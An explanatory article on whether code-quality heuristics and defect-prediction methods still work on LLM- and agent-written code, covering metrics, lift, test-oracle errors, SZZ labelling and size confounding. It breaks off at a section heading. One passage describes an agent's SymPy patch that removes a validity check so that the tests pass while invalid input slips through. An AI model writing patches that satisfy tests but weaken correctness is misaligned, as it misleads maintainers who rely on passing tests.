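# Do classic code-quality heuristics still predict defects in machine-written software?

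## What are code-quality heuristics, and what does it mean for one to predict defects?

Code-quality heuristics are signs of trouble that a tool or a reader can easily find in source code without running it. Examples include a warning from a checking tool, a high complexity score, and a reviewer's sense that a function has grown too long. Software teams have used them for decades to guess where a program has defects, which are faults that make it behave wrongly. Close reading is slow and most changes are harmless, so even a weak hint about where to look can save a team a lot of work.

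Researchers built and tested nearly all of these heuristics on human-written code. Large language models (LLMs) now write much of the new code. Sometimes they write a single function in reply to a prompt, and sometimes they act as coding agents, which edit a whole repository (a project's files and their recorded history) and submit the changes for review. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code-hosting site GitHub recorded one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025 and was processing 275 million a week by early April 2026. Reviewers can use the old heuristics to choose what to read if they still work on machine-written code. Otherwise, sorting the review queue by warnings or complexity is no better than shuffling it, and gives reviewers false confidence in the order.

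Code-quality heuristics may not predict defects as well in machine-written software as they do in human-written software. A heuristic depends on a link between how code looks and whether it is wrong. In human work, difficulty is one plausible cause of that link, because a programmer who struggles with a problem tends to leave tangled code and mistakes in the same place. A language model can produce clean, conventional code for a requirement it has misinterpreted, so the link may be weaker or have a different cause. Only measurement can settle this, and the measurements are easy to misread without a few definitions.

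### Warnings, metrics and smells

Static analysis means using a tool to check source code without running it. The tool reports warnings, each of which gives a line and the rule it breaks. Linters look for suspicious or untidy patterns, such as unused variables. Type checkers verify that each operation receives the right kind of value, for example that a function expecting a number doesn't get text. Platforms such as SonarQube bundle large sets of rules for bugs, security and maintainability. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes three security tools that recur in studies of generated code. Bandit parses a Python program into a tree and runs checks over it, Semgrep matches code against written patterns, and CodeQL follows data from function to function. The paper also identifies a basic weakness of the approach, which is that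 a rule flags its pattern even when the task requires it.

Complexity and size metrics give a number instead of a warning. A code smell is a more loosely defined pattern, such as duplication or an overlong function, that reviewers take as a sign of poor design though it is not itself a fault.

These kinds of heuristic overlap. SonarQube, for instance, has a rule that warns when a function's complexity score is too high, and it classifies that warning as a code smell. A study that counts SonarQube warnings is therefore partly measuring complexity.

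### The metrics and how to compute them

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. To compute it for one function, draw the function as a graph in which each node is a block of straight-line code and each edge is a possible jump from one block to another. With E edges and N nodes, the complexity is

M = E − N + 2

For simple code this equals the number of decision points plus one. Here is a short Python function:

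```python
def count_passes(scores: list[int], pass_mark: int) -> int:
    """Count the scores that reach the pass mark."""
    passes = 0
    for score in scores:
        if score > pass_mark:
            passes += 1
    return passes
```

The loop is one decision (repeat or stop) and the `if` is another, so M is 2 + 1 = 3. The graph gives the same result, since it has six jumps and five blocks, and 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. McCabe suggested a maximum of 10 per function.

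Cognitive complexity is a later metric from Sonar, the company behind SonarQube, and is meant to measure how hard control flow is to follow. Under the rules in Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, each break in the top-to-bottom flow adds one to the score, each level of nesting around that break adds one more, and shorthand that makes code easier to read is ignored. Campbell's example is a function that sums prime numbers with a loop inside a loop, an `if` inside both, and a jump back to the outer loop. The outer loop scores 1, the inner loop 2, the `if` 3 and the jump 1, for a total of 7. A function that picks a word from a three-way `switch` scores 1. Campbell puts the cyclomatic complexity of both functions at 4, although the decision-points-plus-one rule gives 3 for the `switch`, since its default branch is not a decision. Sonar, which sells the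 tool, also calls high scores "strong predictors" of future defects on its page, but offers no evidence there.

Halstead volume treats a program as a string of symbols. Count every operator and operand to get the length N, count the distinct ones to get the vocabulary n, and

V = N × log₂ n

The line `total = price + tax` has two operators and three operands, all different, so V = 5 × log₂ 5, or about 11.6.

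The maintainability index combines volume, cyclomatic complexity and lines of code (L), with higher scores meaning better code:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 M − 16.2 ln L

Some tools rescale the result to run from 0 to 100. Because of its weights, the index mostly measures length. One more decision point lowers it by 0.23 points, while doubling the number of lines lowers it by 11.2, as much as 49 extra decision points, and the larger volume lowers it further.

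### A wrong function with good scores

The function `count_passes` is defective. A score equal to the pass mark should count as a pass, so the comparison should be `>=`, not `>`. This is an ordinary off-by-one error.

The corrected version has the same number of lines, decisions and nesting levels as the faulty one. It also has the same Halstead volume, because `>` and `>=` each count as one operator. Both versions therefore get the same good scores on all four metrics. A type checker accepts both because each compares two integers, and a linter has no general rule against either comparison. The faulty version is wrong because it doesn't match the sentence saying what the function is for, and none of these tools checks the code against that sentence.

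*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case of the same sort from HumanEval, a benchmark of small Python tasks. The task was to return the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's code sorted the elements, but its return statement then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The function looks correct at first glance and passed all of the benchmark's original tests.

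Examples like these show only that a heuristic can miss defects. One that misses most of them may still be worth using if the code it flags is wrong unusually often.

### From warnings to prediction

Whether a heuristic predicts defects depends on how it performs across a group of programs. Suppose it gives at least one warning for 40 of 200 programs. An oracle, which is an independent test, exploit or judgement, is then used to determine which of the 200 are actually defective.

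| | Defective | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not warned | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of all programs that are defective (here 50 of 200, or 25%). Precision is the share of flagged programs that are defective (20 of 40, or 50%). Recall is the share of defective programs that are flagged (20 of 50, or 40%). Lift is precision divided by the base rate. Here it is 2, so a flagged program is twice as likely to be defective as one picked at random. A lift of 1 means the warning gives no information about whether a program is defective.

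Precision is hard to interpret without the base rate. A precision of 50% would be very good if one program in a hundred were defective, but no better than flagging programs at random if half were. Because precision cannot exceed 100%, lift cannot exceed one divided by the base rate. That maximum is 4 in this table, but only 1.25 in a set where 80% of programs fail.

Reviewers usually have time to inspect only part of the code, so recall can be measured at a fixed inspection effort. Suppose they can read 20 of the 200 programs, a budget of 10%, and they choose the 20 with the most warnings. If 12 of those are defective, recall at 10% effort is 12 of the 50 defective programs, or 24%. Reading 20 at random would find 5 on average, or 10%, and a perfect ranking would find 20, or 40%. Tran and colleagues use this kind of measure for changes that introduce security flaws, with budgets from 5% to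 20% of commits. Because their budget counts commits, a one-line change counts the same as a thousand-line one. This favors heuristics that rank long changes first, and a budget measured in lines would be stricter.

In a second version of the invented example, 160 of the 200 programs draw a warning, four times as many as before. Of those 160 programs, 40 are defective, as are 10 of the 40 without a warning. The defect rate is 25% in both groups and lift is exactly 1, so a reviewer could ignore the warnings and lose nothing. A high warning count shows only how often the heuristic fires. Judging whether it predicts defects requires comparing the warned items with the unwarned ones.

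Many studies supply only part of that comparison. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) reports 922 findings from Bandit and 816 from Semgrep across 1,355 Python samples, but those totals alone don't show whether either tool picks out the dangerous files. The study then set aside every file with a finding and searched the rest for exploitable flaws. This is a sensible way to learn what the tools miss, but it fills in only the "not warned" row of the table, and calculating lift requires both rows.

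### Failed tests as the label

Errors in the oracle carry over into all of these statistics. For generated code, the most common oracle is a test suite, and a program that fails a test counts as defective. Tests can miss real defects, and they can also fail correct programs.

Tests miss faults, as the HumanEval example showed. The best-documented case at the scale of real projects concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories. Each task gives an agent an issue report and the code as it stood at the time, and the agent writes a patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset screened by people. All 877 had passed the benchmark's tests, but the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they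 fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

They then built a tool, PatchDiff, that uses a language model to write tests on which the agent's patch and the developers' own patch behave differently. It found differences for 260 of the patches. To see how many of these patches were wrong, they inspected a sample of 77 by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and were uncertain about 51, mostly because the issue report did not specify the behaviour in dispute. Applying the 22-in-77 rate to all 260 gives about 74 wrong patches. Another 23 had failed the developers' tests but were not flagged by PatchDiff. Adding these gives about 97 of 877, so the study estimates that 11% of passing patches are wrong.

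One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When an evaluation setting was off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates raised an error saying that they were imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. Ordinary points then worked and the tests passed, but SymPy also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

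The 11% is less certain than it looks, because it assumes that wrong patches are spread evenly among the 260 and counts every uncertain patch as correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) single out the first assumption in their audit of such studies, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. If all 51 uncertain patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. A later study, *SWE-ABS* by Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), strengthened the tests for the same benchmark and rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. The two figures do not show a trend, because the studies used different agents and tests.

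Tests also reject good code. According to Wu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks in which new tests for their stronger suite required some quirk of the developers' own patch, and they revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Some have overly strict tests that reject working solutions, and others have tests that check too little to catch incomplete fixes.

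Errors on this scale can change a result. If 11% of the 150 "correct" programs in the first invented table were actually wrong, in equal proportion among warned and unwarned programs, the base rate would rise from 25% to 33%, precision would rise from 50% to about 56%, and lift would fall from 2 to 1.7. If all the hidden faults were among the warned programs instead, lift would rise to about 2.7. The effect on lift therefore depends heavily on whether the heuristics also miss the faults that tests miss.

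A maintainer's refusal to accept a patch is another kind of label. The evaluation group METR found, in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025. This is not a defect rate, because maintainers may reject code that works correctly.

### Working exploits as the label

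Some benchmarks test for security flaws by attacking the program. *BaxBench* (2025) has models write web application backends, runs functional tests, and then launches complete attacks against the running server. A successful attack is about as reliable a label for a security flaw as this field has, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the code is secure, because it rules out only the attacks in the benchmark.

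An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to security. BaxBench requires each server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which accepts outside connections, but a Semgrep rule warns against this. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a model which follows the warning typically makes the server reachable only from its own machine. Attacks then can't reach it, so the rate of successful attacks drops even though the code is no safer. In a study that overlooked this, the warning would look like an excellent predictor, because the flagged servers are the ones that attackers can reach. Counting only programs that pass the functional tests removes the problem, since an unreachable server fails them.

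The base rate also limits lift. In the original BaxBench study, attacks succeeded against more than half of the functionally correct programs, on average across models. At that base rate, even a warning that flagged only insecure programs would have a lift below 2.

When no exploit exists, researchers sometimes rely on a judge's verdict instead. For one benchmark, Lunghi and colleagues used a language model as the judge and checked its verdicts against human annotations. They chose not to use the static analyzers to produce the correct labels, because an analyzer's predictions would always match its own labels.

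### Tracing later fixes with the SZZ algorithm

Code in a working project rarely comes with a benchmark's tests or exploits, so researchers wait until someone fixes a bug and then trace the fix back to the change that caused it. The standard method is the SZZ algorithm, named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005. Just-in-time defect prediction, which estimates how likely a change is to introduce a defect at the time it is submitted, gets most of its training labels this way.

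Suppose `count_passes` went into a repository in January and a user reported the fault in June as bug 234. A developer changes `>` to `>=` and writes "fixes #234" in the commit message. SZZ finds the bug number in the message and marks the commit as a fix. It compares the file before and after to find the lines the fix deleted or modified. It then uses the version-control command `git blame` to find which commits had last changed those lines, discards any made after the bug report, and labels the rest as bug-inducing. In this case, it correctly labels the January commit.

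But if someone had re-indented that line in March, the original algorithm would blame the March commit, which changed only the formatting. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) describes several variants that try to filter out such cases by ignoring comments, formatting, merges or refactoring (restructuring that leaves behaviour unchanged). A fix may also tidy up unrelated lines. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a fix that deletes an import statement along with the faulty code, so SZZ may blame the commit that added the import.

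Some bugs can't be traced this way because the fix only adds lines, such as a missing check for an empty list, which leaves no old line to trace. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) lists this and other failures, including bug-introducing commits that the filters discard because they made several changes at once. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17.5% of Linux kernel fixes delete or modify no lines and that in another 7.2% the fault came from a different file, so tracing old lines can't find the cause in nearly a quarter of cases.

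Kernel developers often name the commit that introduced a bug when they fix it, so SZZ can be scored against their labels. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, found that the original SZZ had a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.60 on 200 kernel fixes. About half of the commits it flagged had not introduced the bug, and it missed four in ten of those that had. Two decades of variants had raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.54 to 0.64. An LLM agent that searches the project's history for the cause reached 0.81. The older literature on defect prediction relies on the less accurate labels, though better ones are now possible.

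Errors in SZZ labels can be systematic. When several commits could have introduced a bug, the L-SZZ variant picks the one that changed the most lines. If a study used L-SZZ labels and found that large changes are risky, part of that result would come from the labeling rule.

Defects also take time to be found. Among the Linux kernel vulnerabilities that Tran and colleagues analysed, only 32% were fixed within a year of their introduction and 72% within five years. A study that followed changes for twelve months would have recorded about two thirds of those flawed commits as clean. Vulnerabilities probably stay hidden longer than ordinary bugs, but most agent-written code is still too new for a long follow-up, and a short one will make it appear to have fewer defects than it does.

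### What a fair comparison would need

To compare how well a heuristic predicts defects in machine-written and human code, a study has to use the same tool, version, rules and threshold for both. It also has to use the same oracle to label defects. Human code in old projects usually gets its labels from SZZ over several years, while generated code usually gets them from a test suite within minutes, so a difference in lift between two such datasets could come entirely from the labels.

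The human and machine-written code should also come from tasks of similar kind and difficulty, and be sampled at the same stage of development. Human code in a repository has normally passed review and testing, while benchmark studies often score a model's first attempt. Those attempts include crude failures that any team would have rejected, and these may be the easiest for a heuristic to catch.

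Studies need to control for size because longer code tends to contain more defects and to score worse on nearly every metric. The simplest way is to compare programs of similar length with and without warnings. Another is to test whether the heuristic predicts defects better than a line count does. Tran and colleagues tested six prediction models, one of which uses only the number of lines added. They kept it because it is a competitive baseline.

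Finally, the study should publish the whole table for each group. If 10% of the human programs and 50% of the machine-written ones are defective, the highest possible lift is 10 for the human code and 2 for the machine code, so a lower lift for the machine code might reflect only its higher defect rate. The odds ratio avoids that ceiling. It divides the odds of a defect among programs with warnings by the odds among those without, which for the first invented table is (20/20) ÷ (30/130), or about 4.3. Readers can compute it from the table's four inner cells, but not from a warning count alone.

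## How well did the heuristics predict defects in human-written code?

The classic heuristics predicted defects in human-written code, but weakly and inconsistently. Much of their predictive power came from code size, which most of them partly measure. A metric could rank modules well in one project and be useless in the next. A weak result on machine-written code therefore doesn't by itself show that the heuristics predict defects less well than they used to, since they may have been just as weak on human-written code.

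### Complexity metrics at NASA and Microsoft

During the 1990s researchers argued over which metric was best, but they had little data. In 2007 Tim Menzies, Jeremy Greenwald and Art Frank tried to settle the question with seven data sets from NASA projects. Each data set had about three dozen measurements per module, including line counts, cyclomatic complexity and Halstead's measures. They trained standard data-mining programs to tell defective modules from clean ones, then dropped every measurement that did not improve the predictions. They kept only two or three measurements per data set, and no single measurement was kept in more than half of the data sets. Menzies (2025) concludes in *Retrospective* that any one measurement may be a weak indicator, that several together can give a strong signal, and that the best ones differ from project to project.

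Predictors of this kind often find 70% or more of the defects, according to *Bellwethers* (2017), a later paper on moving them between projects. How useful that recall is depends on how much code the predictor flagged, since flagging 70% of the modules at random would also find about 70% of the defects. Menzies cites a model built for a telecommunications company that caught 87% of code defects and cut inspection effort by 72%. If that saving is relative to reading all the code, reviewers found about three times as many defects per hour as they would have by reading at random.

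Progress then stalled. By 2010, Menzies, Milton and colleagues had reported in *Defect prediction from static code features* that better data-mining technology no longer produced better predictors. Researchers also kept reusing the same few data sets, so often that Menzies, as a journal editor, now rejects papers based on the NASA data without review. Other researchers had found repeated rows and illegal values in the shared data, but when Menzies's group deliberately added more such errors, the predictors performed as well as before. Menzies concludes that data quality matters less than people think. Another possibility is that the predictors relied on something as coarse as module size, which would remain informative despite many errors in the data.

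The Microsoft evidence strengthens that suspicion. *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures* (Nagappan, Ball and Zeller, 2006) studied five large products, including parts of Internet Explorer 6 and the graphics library DirectX. A defect counted only if it caused a failure within six months of release, a customer reported it, and Microsoft later fixed it. The study compared each module's metrics with its number of such defects, where a module is a binary file built from several source files. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 means that the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. Each letter stands for one of the five products, but which one is confidential.

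| Metric, summed over the module | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Executable lines | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Number of classes | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

Complexity predicted defects well in project C and hardly at all in project A. Where it worked, a line count worked equally well, and the first two rows differ by at most 0.03 in every project. No metric had a significant correlation in all five projects. Nagappan and colleagues advise teams to validate complexity metrics on their own project before using them.

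Almost none of the metrics predicted defects in Project D, whose team had already used similar metrics to find and rewrite overly complex code. A team that rewrites whatever code a metric flags removes the metric's predictive value, even if complexity was causing defects. The same could happen with a coding agent that runs a linter and clears every warning before it submits a change.

Nagappan and colleagues then combined the metrics into one regression model per project. The models explained between 58% and 92% of the variance in defects in the data used to fit them. To test prediction, they fitted each model to a random two thirds of the modules and used it to rank the other third, repeating this five times per project. The 25 resulting rank correlations ranged from −0.88 to 0.91, with a median of 0.22, and five were negative. Small test sets account for some of the scatter (one had only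 ten modules), but the gap between the two sets of results is still a good reason to distrust any study that reports only how well a model fits the data used to build it.

### Why controlling for size can erase a correlation

Khaled El Emam and colleagues had raised the size problem some years before the Microsoft study. Earlier work had compared each object-oriented metric with defects without accounting for the size of the class (a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it). In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, a 1999 technical report that became a journal article in 2001, El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel show what can go wrong, using an invented numerical example about coupling, which is how much a class depends on other classes.

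| | Faulty, among high-coupling classes | Faulty, among low-coupling classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 220 classes | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |
| Large classes only | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Small classes only | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |

In the top row, coupling looks like an excellent predictor. The base rate is 50%, so high coupling has a lift of 1.65, and the odds ratio is 22.9. In every other row, coupling makes no difference, and the odds ratio is 1. The association in the top row arises entirely because large classes usually have high coupling and are usually faulty, so high coupling indicates only that a class is probably large.

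A reviewer who only wants to find faults could still do better than chance here by flagging high-coupling classes. Flagging large classes would work better, because 91% of them are faulty, compared with 83% of high-coupling classes, and a line count is easier to get. But the advantage may disappear once reading time is considered. If large classes are ten times as long as small ones, a large class is ten times as likely to be faulty but also takes ten times as long to read, so the reviewer finds faulty classes at the same rate per line in both groups.

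To look for this effect in real code, El Emam and colleagues took 174 C++ classes from a telecommunications framework. Failures in the field had exposed faults in 70 of them. For each metric they fitted a logistic regression without size, and then again with size included:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × metric + β₂ × lines of code

Here p is the probability that a class is faulty. With the last term present, β₁ measures how the odds of a fault change with the metric among classes of the same length. The table below shows β₁ as an odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase in the metric, where 1 means no association.

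| Metric | Rank correlation with lines of code | Odds ratio, metric alone | Odds ratio, size included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cyclomatic complexity of the methods | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Methods that a call to the class can trigger | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods that a subclass adds | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Coupling to other classes | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of cohesion among methods | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

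All five metrics were associated with faults when tested alone, but none was significantly associated with them once the model included class size. El Emam and colleagues concluded that earlier validation studies may have shown little more than that larger classes have more faults.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. For total complexity, the reported coefficient and p-value imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.9 for the adjusted odds ratio, which includes the original 1.74. Complexity and length rise together so closely that 174 classes are too few to separate their effects. The study did not detect any contribution from complexity beyond size, but it could have missed a useful one.

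Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, argued that size is not a confounder, because a confounder has to come causally before the variable it distorts, and a class's size cannot be measured before many of these metrics. The objection has some merit. If adding branches to a class makes it longer, then length is a mediator, and holding it constant removes part of the branches' real effect. A regression gives the same coefficients whether size is a confounder or a mediator, so it cannot be used to tell which is correct. For someone choosing what to review, though, this distinction matters less than whether a metric improves on predictions from line count alone.

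Later results were less uniform. In *Does class size matter?*, Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) examined seven metrics in 23 systems, using repeated resampling to estimate how much of each metric's link with defects runs through size. The path through size was consistently significant only for coupling; for the other metrics it appeared in some systems but not others. This tempers El Emam's result, which rested on a single system, although the two studies addressed slightly different questions. A mediation test shows whether some of the association runs through size, whereas a reviewer needs to know how much association remains once size is accounted for. Tahir and colleagues recommend checking for the effect in each data set instead of assuming it. That is sound advice for generated code too, since the usual relation between length and complexity may not hold there.

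### Static-analysis warnings

Static analysis warnings point to specific suspected mistakes, so they might be expected to predict defects better than complexity scores do. Early results from Microsoft were encouraging. In *Static Analysis Tools as Early Indicators of Pre-Release Defect Density*, Nagappan and Ball (2005) studied 199 components of Windows Server 2003, totalling 22 million lines of code. They compared the density of defects found by two static analysis tools with the density found by testing and other checks before release. The rank correlation was 0.58 for PREfix, which simulates execution along selected paths through the program, and 0.37 for PREfast, a lighter tool that developers run on their own machines. A model combining the two reached 0.50 to 0.56 on components that were not used to build it.

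Counting defects per thousand lines deals with the most obvious size problem, although two ratios with the same denominator can correlate even when their numerators do not. The study also reports that the tools' findings correctly classified 83% of components as fault-prone or not. That figure is hard to interpret because Nagappan and Ball withheld the split between false positives and false negatives to protect proprietary information. If 83% of the components were not fault-prone, labeling every component that way would have been just as accurate.

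Nagappan and Ball hypothesized that code with many shallow errors, such as uninitialized variables, probably also has deeper errors of design and function. They did not expect the tools to find most defects directly. Their hypothesis assumes that both kinds of error share a cause, which may not be true for language models.

Static analysis tools did badly at finding bugs directly. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Habib and Pradel tested SpotBugs, Infer and Error Prone on a collection of real Java bugs. Together, the tools found 27 of 594 bugs, or 4.5%, according to Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski's *Are automated static analysis tools worth it?* (2021). This recall is very low, though the lift could still be high. It also reflects a limit of the rules in use at the time, and perhaps not of static analysis itself. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis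 Tools Find More Defects?* (2023), Mehrpour and LaToza turned issues from manual code reviews into rules and estimated that static analysis might detect as many as three quarters of all bugs. However, that estimate doesn't account for false alarms, and a rule broad enough to catch most bugs may flag a lot of sound code.

Many of the rules in general-purpose tools concern style and readability. Sonar has said that it expects zero false positives from SonarQube's reliability and maintainability rules. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes* (Lenarduzzi et al., 2019) reports the result of comparing SonarQube's issues with actual faults. This result is compatible with Sonar's claim, because a tool can be right that every line it flags breaks a rule, even when breaking the rule has almost nothing to do with whether the program works.

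Trautsch and colleagues did the most careful test of warnings. They ran the Java checker PMD on every file in every commit of 23 Apache projects, nearly 29,000 commits. Their labels were unusually clean because four people labeled every line of each bug fix, whereas most studies use SZZ to pick the relevant lines. They kept only the lines on which at least three people agreed, which left 1,723 bugs. They then measured warnings per line in each changed file and subtracted the project's average at that time.

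Trautsch and colleagues found that bugs entered files with fewer warnings than the rest of the project, the opposite of what the heuristic predicts. This was because warning density in these projects fell over the years, so files that developers were working on tended to be cleaner than old, untouched code. Compared with other changes, bug-introducing changes did involve files with slightly higher warning density. The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.05 with all 314 PMD rules and 0.10 with a default set of 49. A delta of 0.10 means that in a random pair of one bug-introducing and one harmless change, the bug-introducing one has the higher warning density about 55% of the time. Trautsch and colleagues call both effects negligible. The smaller rule set did better, which suggests that teams should choose their rules rather than enable all of them.

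An earlier paper from the same group, *A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution* (2019), found fewer defects per line in projects that ran PMD as part of their build. PMD may have reduced defects, or careful teams may be more likely to install checkers, as the paper points out. Even if PMD does help, the finding is about the benefit of fixing warnings and doesn't show that the remaining warnings predict defects well.

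In 2014, Rahman and colleagues compared warnings from FindBugs, Jlint and PMD with statistical defect predictors built on metrics. Later authors disagree about the result. Menzies reports no significant difference in cost-effectiveness, while Trautsch and colleagues report that FindBugs beat the statistical predictors and PMD did not. In both accounts, PMD, a general-purpose checker, did not outperform the metrics.

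### Code smells

Research on code smells reached a similar conclusion. Hall and colleagues found in 2014 that some smells have a statistically significant but small effect on faults. A study with enough files can detect an effect that is too small to help anyone choose what to review.

The label "smell" also covers very different things. *Follow Your Nose* (Amit, Ben Ezra and Feitelson, 2021) examined which smells behave as if they cause low quality, so that removing them would improve the code. It checked 151 smells reported by the tool CheckStyle in 31,687 Java files from 677 active GitHub repositories. Fewer than 20% of the smells were potentially causal, and the evidence was robust for only a handful. The strongest concerned simplicity, defensive programming and abstraction. Files free of the potentially causal smells were 50% more likely to be of high quality, so a well-chosen list of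 smells is a useful indicator. But developers left most smells in place and tended to remove the easy ones instead of those that mattered, so a falling smell count may be a poor measure of code quality.

Limited evidence suggests that expert opinion is a fair guide to which code smells matter. *Does Code Smell Frequency Have a Relationship with Fault-proneness?* (2023) rated the impact of 13 smells as low, moderate or high based on their correlation with faults. Its ratings matched those of at least one of two experts for 11 of the smells. The exceptions were Complex Class and Large Class, the two smells closest to simple measures of size.

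### Predicting from the change instead of the file

Reviewers usually see a change rather than a finished file, and by the 2000s researchers had begun to predict defects from changes. This is called just-in-time prediction, and Kamei and colleagues gave it its modern form in 2013. Their metrics describe the size of a change, how widely it spreads across files and subsystems, the history of the files it touches, and its author's experience. They also introduced a scoring method that ranks changes by likely defects per unit of inspection effort. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier work and reports that measures of change and history can predict defects better than static properties of the code. Menzies, whose reputation rests on static measures, now also thinks this may be true.

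Size is hard to beat as a predictor for commits too. Zeng and colleagues showed in 2021 that a simple model using a single measure of churn could match far more complicated ones, including neural networks that read the code and the commit message. More recently, *KG-Commit* tried to improve on this by assessing each new commit with a continuously updated graph of the project's files, code structure and past commits. In an online test on 11 Apache projects, it beat LApredict, a single-measure model of this kind, on 10. So there is predictive information beyond size, though extracting it takes a more complex model. *KG-Commit*'s overall AUC was 0.809, meaning it rates a random bug-introducing commit as riskier than a random clean one about 81% of the time.

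An example from the same paper shows a defect that the simpler heuristics miss. A developer moves the file `Config.java` to another package without changing its contents. The commit is tiny and its code looks harmless, but the project no longer builds because a second file, which the commit does not touch, still imports `Config` from the old location.

Some published file-level results are also inflated. Hesamolhokama and colleagues, citing their own earlier work, report that the same files often appear in both the training and test data with the same labels, so a model can score well by memorizing which files were buggy.

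### Why models failed to transfer, and what that implies for agents

The heuristics did worst at predicting defects for teams with no defect history of their own, which are the teams that most need a predictor. Nagappan, Ball and Zeller tried each of their five Microsoft models on the other four products. Of the 20 pairings, two gave significant correlations on both of the measures they used, two on only one, and 16 on neither. The models that transferred came from projects with a similar pattern of defects, concentrated in a small number of modules. In 2009 Zimmermann and colleagues tested a wider range of projects and also found that most models did not work outside the project they came from.

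Defect predictors trained on one company's code sometimes work on another's if the training data is filtered first. *On the Relative Value of Cross-Company and Within-Company Data for Defect Prediction*, by Turhan, Menzies and colleagues, found that the conditions under which a company can use another's data unchanged "turn out to be quite few". Predictions improved when the researchers kept only the outside modules whose measurements most resembled the local ones. Menzies recalls that with this kind of matching, models from Turkish makers of household appliances predicted errors in NASA systems. He suspects from this that many of the distinctions people draw between kinds of software are spurious. However, the method depends on finding similar modules, and a new kind of code may not have close matches in the old data.

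McIntosh and Kamei showed in 2018 that the properties of bug-introducing changes shift over time even within a single project, so a model trained on older changes becomes less accurate on new ones. A fair test must therefore train the model only on past changes and evaluate it on later ones.

All this gave reason to doubt, before anyone had measured it, that a model fitted to human code would work on code from agents. Such a model learns how often code with certain measurements was defective in one setting, and it works elsewhere only if that relation still holds. El Emam's invented classes show how the relation can break. Suppose the fault rates stay at 91% for large classes and 9% for small ones, but a new author gives high coupling to half of the classes in each group. Of the 110 high-coupling classes, 50 large ones and 5 small ones are now faulty. That is 50%, the same as the base rate,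 so the lift of coupling has fallen from 1.65 to 1. Large and small classes are each as likely to be faulty as before, but large classes are no longer more likely than small ones to have high coupling.

An agent could easily be such an author. It may comment everything, split code into many short functions, or produce large changes as readily as small ones, and any of these habits would change what a given score means. Some just-in-time metrics have no clear meaning for an agent. Its account may have thousands of earlier commits or none, and neither number measures experience as Kamei and colleagues meant it.

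Some of these heuristics may also carry over to agent-written code, because language models learned to program largely from human code and agents often work in repositories where people set the conventions and write the tests. Size may carry over best, since a longer change gives any author more chances to make a mistake. But even human teams at a single company, writing in similar languages, mostly could not share a model. A team that wants to apply a risk model or a complexity threshold to agent-written changes would have to test it on such changes with known outcomes, and test it again after each update to the agent. Developers can replace an agent's language model within months, while the bug fixes that show which changes were defective may take years to arrive.

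## Does machine-written code trigger the heuristics more or less often than human code?

Studies disagree about whether machine-written or human code triggers more warnings, mostly because they count different things. The closest comparison so far used files from the same projects. The two kinds of code had almost the same complexity, but the machine-written files had about 10% more warnings per line. The clearest difference is in security warnings, which machine-written code triggered more often in both of the largest comparisons. These results show how often the heuristics fire, not how well they predict defects.

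### Three conflicting results

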